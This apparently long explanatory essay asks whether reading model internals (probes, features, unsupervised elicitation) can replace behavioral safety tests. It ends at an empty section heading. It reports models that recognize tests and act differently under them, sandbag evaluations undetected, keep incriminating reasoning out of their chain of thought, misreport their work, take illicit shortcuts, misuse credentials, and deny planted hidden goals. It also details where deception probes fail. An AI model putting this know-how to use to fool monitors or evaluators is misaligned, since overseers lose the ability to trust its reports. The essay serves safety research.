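# Can reading a model's internals replace behavioral safety tests, or does it still depend on human readers?

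## What behavioral tests cannot show, and the case for looking inside

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computation. Behavioral evaluation, which is far more common in AI safety, judges a model only by its outputs or actions on chosen inputs. Developers give a model questions, requests and simulated tasks, score the responses, and take a good score as evidence that the model will behave well in ordinary use. But a model can pick up on signs that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. Many researchers hope that studying the computation directly will supply the evidence that tests cannot. Others doubt it, because people, or models that learned from human writing, still have to decide what the numbers inside a network mean.

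The study of network internals predates concern about AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces it to the 1980s, when Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of one concept over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus looked inside a network that classified images and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers studied what grammatical information they could recover from a layer. Much current work is called mechanistic interpretability, a term Barez and colleagues reserve for research that both examines internal components and tests causal claims by changing them. They also warn that many studies assume, largely without testing it, that understanding a model makes it safer.

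### What an evaluator can see

A language model is a neural network that uses a long chain of arithmetic to predict what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer below. The final layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one piece of text. Activations change with the input, but the weights, which are the numbers that govern the arithmetic, are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model runs.

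A neuron is a single unit of the network, whose value a researcher can read for any input. A neuron often does not stand for one thing, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons, so researchers also work with directions. A direction gives a fixed amount by which to multiply each number in an activation. The sum of the results measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. For example, if an activation held only three numbers, (2, 0, 1), and the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sum would be 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Real activations hold many more numbers, but the calculation is the same. If the sum is high on passages about contracts and low on other text, a researcher may conclude that the direction represents contracts, but that label is the researcher's interpretation and not a result of the calculation.

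Evaluators differ in how much of a model they can examine. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, as ordinary users of a commercial model do. White-box access also lets them read the weights and activations, change an internal value, and observe how the output changes. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, and that one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyze model internals.

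A test that relies on a model's chain of thought, the working text that current reasoning models write before they answer, is still a behavioral evaluation. The chain of thought is easily mistaken for a view of the model's internals, but the model produces it token by token like any other text, so it counts as output.

### Why a finite test leaves the question open

A behavioral safety test records what a model does in a finite list of situations. Model A might follow its developer's rules everywhere, while model B follows them in situations that show signs of being a test and breaks them in all others. If every situation on the list shows such signs, the two models' records will match, and an evaluator who has only the record cannot tell which model produced it. Adding more situations does not help if they show the signs too.

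*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this argument formally, under the name normative indistinguishability. H is the set of all possible interaction histories (sequences of inputs and responses), and H_E is the finite part of H that an evaluation E can produce. An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how the model acts after every history, through a policy π_θ(a | h, z). This policy gives the probability of action a after history h, given a signal z, which is any information that reaches the model and correlates with the presence of the test. Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware when its policy depends on such a signal. The definition doesn't require intention or self-knowledge, so a model that merely breaks when the formatting changes can satisfy it. A test record cannot distinguish that model from one that deliberately changes its behavior for the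 test.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behavior only on H_E, which is finite. It also assumes that the hypotheses under consideration include policies that condition on z, and that at least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, coincide on all of H_E and diverge somewhere outside it. Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of each history the test could produce in terms of the evaluator's choice of inputs, the distribution of the signal under E, and the model's action probabilities. The inputs and the signal do not depend on which hypothesis is true, and the action probabilities agree by assumption. So θ and θ′ give every possible record the same probability, and no rule that passes or fails models on their records can do better than chance at telling the two apart.

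The proof is short because it assumes that θ and θ′ agree on the test and diverge elsewhere, and the conclusion follows almost by definition. Such pairs exist for any finite test of a flexible enough system, whether or not the system responds to signs of testing. Evaluation awareness gives a reason to take the badly behaved member of the pair seriously. Without it, a policy that follows the rules in thousands of varied cases and then departs from them would be a strange coincidence, but a model that can detect tests would produce this pattern with one simple rule, such as following the rules only when it detects a test. The theorem still assigns no probability to the pattern, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. A developer can argue that its training makes such a model improbable without contradicting the theorem, but it needs evidence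 from somewhere other than the test record.

A small simulation by Santos-Grueiro illustrates how much a behavioral record can miss. Agents cross a grid that contains fatal lava tiles. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe path when guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut when they are not. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the careful agent fails 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates are 0.024% and 48.381%, respectively.

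Santos-Grueiro then built a real language model with the same structure. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same prompts under two system preambles, with REFUSE as the correct label under the evaluation preamble and COMPLY under the deployment one. On new prompts with the original preambles, the model chose the intended label every time. When he reworded the preambles but kept their meaning, it chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and in two thirds of cases it produced no valid label at all. The experiment shows that such a conditional policy can exist in a modern model and that ordinary fine-tuning can install one. It is poor evidence that normal training would produce one unprompted, since the researcher wrote the switch into the data. Any tester who varied the phrasing would also detect a crude switch that depends on exact phrases.

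That suggests the behavioral evaluator's best defense is to make tests realistic, and Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how much a model's behavior can then differ between test and deployment. Let R be the regime, test or deployment, each with probability one half, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z;R) measures how much the observations reveal about the regime. The probability of any action can differ between test and deployment by at most √(2 · I(Z;R)). If tests look exactly like real use, the information is zero and the model must take each action with the same probability in both regimes. But the bound loosens quickly. The observations can reveal at most about 0.69 nats. A leak of 0.005 nats, under one percent of that maximum, already permits a gap of ten percentage points, and at 0.5 nats the bound rules out nothing. Because Z includes everything the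 model observes, a test that concentrates on rare and dangerous situations leaks information through its subject matter alone.

### How often models recognize tests

Leaks of this kind are now routine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which drew press coverage in early December 2026, gives no rates but explains why they happen. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behavior, so an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Simulations that start from real conversations have the same problem, because a second model has to invent the tool responses and its errors reveal the simulation. In a separate post on situational awareness, OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioral alignment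 evaluations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models' behavior on a safety test with their behavior in comparable real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets in the middle of a task. According to a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from anonymized logs of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Infobae reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. In those real cases the models mistook genuine work for a test, so recognition, as measured this way, is noisy in both directions. The measure is also incomplete, because a model can notice the signs of a test without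 writing about them.

The effect on behavior was the opposite of the one in the story of Model B. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of this. When a model worked out that the test concerned respect for warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it wrongly guessed that the test concerned resistance to malicious instructions planted in the task, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, while telling it the right or the wrong objective moved its score substantially in opposite directions. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

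This counts against the assumption that models behave better when they are being tested. The test scores are still unreliable, because a score that depends on the model's guess about whether it is being tested can be too high or too low. But OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking models even where its estimates of their failure rates were wrong.

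An outside experiment from the same month found a model that did behave better when told of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a honeypot, a task environment with a tempting illicit shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying, in effect, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The newer Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 53% of runs with it and 57% without it. The work took a couple of days and covers one deliberately obvious environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result need not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentions a test and also hints at what the test measures.

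System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a release, suggest that models' awareness of being tested has risen across generations. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Forkast, citing the Sol card, reports that the rate of verbalized metagaming was higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* is dated 17 November 2026). In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the group Neo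 Research had found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

All of these figures depend on what models write down, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations (sandbagging) without being detected. Those conditions were adversarial, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, but its *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

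Behavioral tests can also adapt as they run. OpenAI now gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehavior, altering the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. This kind of search is good at finding faults, but when it finds none, the evaluator still has only a finite record of behavior, though a somewhat longer one.

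### The case for looking inside

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a model's inputs and outputs. Santos-Grueiro himself concludes that restoring verifiability would require information from beyond behavior. A model's response to an input is computed from its weights, so if two models of the same design respond differently to any input, their weights differ. A difference in behavior that the tests miss is therefore reflected in the weights, which the developer already has.

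Model B's output can depend on whether it is being tested only if some quantity inside it separates test situations from others. The model computes that quantity during the test, while its behavior is faultless, so an evaluator who could read it would detect the difference in treatment without ever seeing the behavior change. The same reading might distinguish the fragile model from the one that behaves well because it is being tested, which the test outputs cannot do. However, the quantity may stay constant during a test, so the evaluator has to compare the test with other situations to notice it, and somebody has to choose those situations.

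According to Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove this behavior, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better. Later researchers could predict from the models' activations, with high accuracy, whether the trigger was active, but they already knew what the trigger was because other researchers had planted it.

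Barez and colleagues give other reasons, unrelated to evaluation awareness, why behavioral tests fall short. Two models can give the same answers on a benchmark while one relies on features that generalize and the other on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. Benchmark questions leak into training data. Some models also keep learning after release, so the evaluation applies to an earlier version than the one in use. Readings of activations would also go out of date, though a laboratory could in principle repeat them on the running model.

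*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made an early case for giving auditors access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. It argued that this access lets them mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what it is capable of. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability research to a brain scan with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He set 2027 as the target for methods that reliably detect most problems in a model. The analogy overstates the current state of the art, because doctors have long experience of what disease looks like on a scan, and nobody has comparable experience with dishonest models.

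The difficulty is reading a model's weights once we have them. Model B's weights contain its double standard in the sense that a library in an unknown language contains what its books say. Santos-Grueiro argues that evidence from beyond behavior is necessary, but cautions that it remains an open problem to show that a given internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic.

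### The inspectability problem, and its return

Safety researchers have long criticized the tools of AI ethics, and their criticism bears on that difficulty. The tools include model cards, which are short documents that state a model's intended uses and measured performance; fairness audits, which compare a system's decisions or error rates across groups of people; and explanations, which identify the parts of an input that drove a decision. All of them depend on someone being able to judge the system's behavior. This works well for a system that grants loans, because anyone can count refusals by group, and a rejected applicant can see whether the stated reason makes sense.

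The objection is that this dependence on human readers becomes a liability as systems grow more capable, because a method of assurance fails once people can no longer inspect and understand what it certifies. A model card can report only the behaviors that its writers thought to measure and knew how to grade. If a model recognizes audits, an audit shows only how it behaves when audited. Barez and colleagues point out that standard attribution methods rank inputs by importance but leave out the computation that connects those inputs to the output. Automation can solve part of the problem, but Santos-Grueiro reviews work which found that models acting as judges may fail to score answers reliably on tasks they cannot solve themselves.

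The Fable 5.2 experiment gave a small example. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work seemed so honest that the grader appeared to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers its own code used. A patient reader could check this because the evidence was a short program, but the inspectability problem concerns cases where no such reader exists.

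Interpretability does not require anyone to grade a model's behavior, but it still depends on human readers. An activation is a long list of numbers that no one can read directly. Someone has to decide which pattern in the numbers counts as a unit, name it, and judge whether the name fits, using concepts people already have. When there are too many patterns for people to handle, they hand the job to a language model, which learned its concepts from human writing. If the model under study computes something for which there is no human concept, or represents a familiar concept in a disguised form, the reader will miss it or mislabel it, and inspection would then be limited by the labeling of internals instead of the grading of outputs.

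Published work gives this rejoinder some support. Barez and colleagues write that manual inspection of internal components is impractical at current model sizes, so some automation is necessary, but that human judgment remains essential. They also write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, when they should test them rigorously. Judging plausibility means judging how well a finding matches the reader's expectations, and the inspectability problem casts doubt on that judgment.

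This reply proves less than it first appears to, because some forms of dependence on people are more damaging than others. People decided that a smoke detector should respond to smoke, but its reliability doesn't depend on their opinion, because anyone can test it with a lit match. A reading of a model's internals could be trusted in the same way if researchers could check it against cases where they know the right answer, or change the internal value and see whether behavior changes as predicted. Without such a check, the reading rests on the reader's judgment alone. Whether people are involved therefore matters less than what role they play and whether evidence can prove them wrong.

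A human reader can be involved at many steps between an activation and a safety claim. Researchers may train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a concept they have already defined. They may instead let an algorithm find recurring patterns, called features, and name them afterwards. They can also trace how internal components combine to produce a behavior and alter those components to test the explanation, or have a second model describe an activation in words. Auditors then use these readings to investigate a particular model, and a developer or regulator decides whether the findings justify a claim that the model is safe to use. The questions at each step are who chose the concept, who named the result, and what would show that the reading is wrong.

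Suppose an evaluator reports, based on a model's activations, that the model registered it was being tested. Someone chose that concept, defined it by collecting examples of tests and of ordinary use, and attached its name to a direction in the activations. That direction might instead track the stiff, formal wording common in test prompts. The reading would be wrong if the activation along that direction stayed high on real requests with the same wording, and it would be in doubt if researchers suppressed that activation and the model's behavior under test stayed the same.

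## Probes: detecting a concept people have already defined

A probe is the simplest way to take a reading of this kind. It receives an activation and returns a score for one concept. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes that score whether a prompt belongs to a test or to ordinary use. Their study shows that people make many decisions before a probe can produce a score.

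### How people build a probe

The researchers first chose the concept and then wrote examples of it. For the probe they came to rely on, they used pairs of short exchanges. In both exchanges, the user asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated and offered the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. The assistant's reply began with A in one exchange, which the researchers labeled as testing, and with B in the other, which they labeled as deployment. This defines the concept indirectly, because the training examples contain a claim about being tested but no actual tests.

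Nguyen and colleagues ran the examples through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and recorded the activation h at the answer token in each of its 80 layers. To fit the classifier, they took the difference between the average h over the testing examples and the average over the deployment examples, which gave a direction, w. For a new prompt, the probe multiplies the activation at each token by w, entry by entry, adds up the products as in the contracts example, and averages the sums over the tokens.

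A linear probe's score is w·h + b, where w·h is that sum of products and b is a constant that shifts the scale so that the dividing line falls at zero. Researchers often find w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them to separate the labeled examples as well as possible and turns each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). In the contracts example, w·h was 2.0, so if b were −1.5, the score would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.62.

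Someone then has to set the threshold above which the probe flags an input. Nguyen and colleagues chose the value that best balanced detecting tests against wrongly flagging deployment prompts on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. They trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six sets of training examples and 80 layers, and used the same part of the dataset to pick the best layer for each set. The fitting is automatic, but people chose the concept, the examples, their labels, the layer, the tokens, the kind of classifier and the threshold.

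The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe ranks most pairs backwards. For example, if three test prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

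The six best probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. Nguyen and colleagues continued with one that scored 0.816 and generalized best to other datasets. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598, so the probe was not just measuring length or formatting. But a probe trained only on the difference between the answers yes and no, with no mention of testing, scored 0.682, which gave it more than half of the chosen probe's margin over chance. The scores are also probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the layers and to report the results.

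Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets used to study deception. It classed 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as tests, 94.2% in a sandbagging set, 80.59% in a roleplaying set, and 37.04% in a set called AI Liar. They concluded that many current safety tests already look artificial to the model. Among the prompts with the most extreme scores, they found that those classed as tests often contained more structured formatting, and that ordinary users' math questions could score as tests if they resembled benchmark problems. So the suspicion that such a direction tracks the style of test prompts is partly right, but this doesn't settle whether the model recognizes tests, because style is one of the cues it could use to do so.

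### Deception probes and their scores

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also used insider trading and roleplaying to test the best-known deception probe, which they described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it is not allowed to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie.

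The training data were much simpler. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which rebuilt the method at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a set of factual statements, each paired with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that told the model to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the five tokens before the cut, at a single layer. The probe scores a new response by averaging over all its tokens except any reasoning. The threshold is the score that only 1% of replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, should exceed.

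*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, and Cooney and colleagues give its original detection rate as at least 96% at 1% false positives. But they could reproduce that rate only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the everyday replies, whereas the described method averages the scores within each reply and takes the 99th percentile of those averages. With the threshold set as described, detection on the roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe's direction and its ranking of the examples had not changed.

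Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether such probes still work on data unlike their training data. Linear probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on data like the training data. But the probes trained on instructed lies about facts scored between 0.147 and 0.753 on a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief. Style changes, such as replies in pirate slang or academic prose, reduced the probe on the largest model to chance. When Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the probes averaged about 0.98 on the other four. For style, at least, much of the weakness came from the narrow training examples people had chosen rather than from a missing signal.

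In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth probes fitted only on contexts in which the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, meaning that they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. This is probably because a compliant model's answer always matches the true answer, so a probe can learn to detect either one. When the model lies, a probe that learned to track the model's answer is wrong every time. The information was in the activations throughout, but the compliant examples did not determine which of the two quantities the probe should detect.

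### False alarms

Even a probe that performs as reported can raise mostly false alarms when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of those 10,094 alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 with no loss of detection.

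The share of alarms that are true depends on how common deception is. If an auditor uses prompts that make the model deceive in 100,000 of a million responses, the same probe gives 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones. The probe is therefore much more useful for such audits than for monitoring everyday traffic.

AUROC does not show this, because it averages over all thresholds and a monitor has to work at a strict one. If 2% of honest responses score above every deceptive response and the other 98% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.98, yet the probe detects nothing at a threshold that permits 1% false positives. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, reports a milder case. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of the positive cases at 2% false positives and 18.9% at 1%. In the example above, a detection rate of 18.9%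 would mean 19 true alarms instead of 95. The agents in that experiment also ran on Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts.

Probes have since improved at low false-positive rates. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on 152,980 transcripts, and some read many layers and tokens at once. In tests of simulated sabotage by an agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong language model that read the agent's actions. However, they set these thresholds on the test data, and they still list false positives as a possible obstacle to deployment.

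A laboratory could use the probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and have people or another model examine what it flags. That works if the transcript shows whether the flag is correct. An agent's sabotage usually leaves traces in its actions, but a lie about the model's own goals may leave none. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A reviewer who read the two denials could not tell them apart, so reviewers would be unable to confirm the probe's flags in the cases where reading internals could help most.

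### Who decides what counts as deception

Every score so far depends on the labels being correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also worked on the 2025 deception probe.

Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behavior need not involve a plan. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the models described in the previous section, which Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code on a cue. Telling reflex from planned deception requires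 varying the situation to see whether the behavior depends on what the target believes, which simple conversational tests seldom do.

Role play is a second source of doubt. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a reply written as fiction, with stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK would count that reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model intended to deceive the person who wrote the prompt. When they asked Gemini what job someone who writes such prompts most likely has, AI safety researcher was among its most common guesses. They have similar doubts about the insider-trading scenario, where the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha.

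A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Prompting Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, and it would be wrong to label it a lie.

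Labeling errors add to the problem. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset that labels a model as lying when it answers a question correctly under neutral wording and incorrectly under pressure. A model used to check the answer key disagreed with it on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If the key is wrong, a model can be labeled as lying for giving the right answer under pressure.

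A probe trained on such labels learns the labeler's category, whatever that category contains. Kumar found that in 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probe scored these examples just like the real lies. On the largest model, its AUROC was 1.000 for the examples where the model had lied and 0.998 for those where it had not. The probe had detected the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out, and it was still nearly perfect when measured against its labels.

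### Replies: a narrower target and planted lies

One reply is to take the labels from the chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is in little doubt. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. Smith and colleagues point out that a test built this way cannot distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects talk about deception, and a probe would be most valuable for catching unwritten deception.

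Hollinsworth and colleagues instead try to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They treat a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. Their training data rely on the first condition, so anyone can check a label by reading the transcript. Another language model, given a similar definition, disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of the labels. This approach is clearer, but Smith and colleagues caution that someone still has to do the hard part, which is establishing what the model believes, and the doubts about reflexes, role play and altered beliefs also apply to that question.

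Researchers can also train a model to tell a particular lie, so that they know the truth in advance. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen into 13 such models. Some treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, some invent academic citations on AI safety, and some deliberately fail at mathematics in English. The models mention the behavior in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. Cooney and colleagues also checked the models on tasks where the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as translating a sentence into French, where the ending of a participle depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen version's output reflected the trained belief about gender in 78% of these cases.

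Detectors that worked on instructed lies did badly on planted ones. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which chance is 0.5. The 2025 deception probe fell from a median of 0.85 to 0.52. A probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The 2025 probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on everyday replies no longer separated them. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only the lies that showed up there.

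Testing lie detectors on planted lies is circular. To show that a planted lie is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that some method already catches. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence, though the detectors may still contribute to a wider audit.

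The strongest reply to this pessimism comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tried their larger probes on seven of these models and an eighth of their own. For five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models and 0.63 for the model that fails at mathematics. AUROC depends only on ranking, so these figures avoid the threshold problem. A simpler method, which requires no trained probe, is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it assigns to admitting and to denying the lie. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most flexible probe. On this test, reading the activations added little to the information in the model's output probabilities.

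A good probe can still give false reassurance, as it did with the eighth model. This model's system prompt says whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. For enterprise customers, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials with a 2% false positive rate. For free customers, the model behaves normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials that it has this goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-customer persona, may not believe that it has the goal. Even if they are right, an auditor who questions the model only as a free customer gets a clean result from a model that misbehaves with enterprise customers.

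The researchers explain the failure on the mathematics model in the same way. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once an example of the deliberate mistakes appeared in the conversation. Without a follow-up like this, nobody could tell whether the probe had missed a belief or the model lacked one.

### Probes without labels

Perhaps a probe could avoid the trouble with labels by doing without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that uses only the logic of yes-or-no questions. They wanted to find what a model knows, as distinct from what it says, including on questions where human judges make mistakes.

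The method, contrast-consistent search, takes each question twice, once with Yes attached and once with No. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the attached word. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that are consistent and confident, by minimizing

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, whereas two values of 0.5 give 0.25. The probe is trained without labels for which answers are correct. Across six models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' probes beat the accuracy of asking the model directly by 4% on average, and they stayed accurate when the models were prompted to answer incorrectly.

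Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than knowledge can also pass this test. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a sport, a probe can return 1 for the Yes version and 0 for the No version when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Its loss is exactly zero, although its output does not depend on which answer is right. In their experiments, the search settled on whichever feature of the activations was most prominent, which was sometimes not knowledge. They also expected later methods to have trouble distinguishing what the model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

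A direction and its exact opposite pass the test equally well, so someone must also decide which end means true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, choose the end that gives the higher AUROC, much as Burns and colleagues did. Computing an AUROC requires knowing the right answers, so this last step depends on human labels.

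Later methods still have the problem of prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a different method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning on such labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones for small training sets. But when the method's developers tried to use it to elicit a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no way to guess, it did no better than random.

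Canavan and colleagues tested several methods under harder, more realistic conditions. In one test, the methods had to sort political statements by factual rating, but the statements also had an unrelated partisan leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning instead. Other tests used questions with no definite answer, or training sets in which nearly every example was correct, as would happen in a search for rare malicious code. No method performed reliably across these conditions, and combining several label-free predictors helped only partly.

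They also trained a probe on labeled comparisons of numbers, which anyone can answer correctly, hoping its direction would carry over to harder questions. This did not work reliably either, even in combination with the label-free methods. A person can notice that a probe has found partisanship instead of truth on everyday questions, but not on the questions Burns and colleagues had in mind, which people cannot answer.

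## Features and neurons: naming what was found

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for. Researchers can also start with the network's own neurons, or with patterns that an algorithm finds in its activations, and try to work out what each one stands for. They don't have to define a concept like deception in advance, but someone still has to name what is found, and this has proved hard even for single neurons.

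### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

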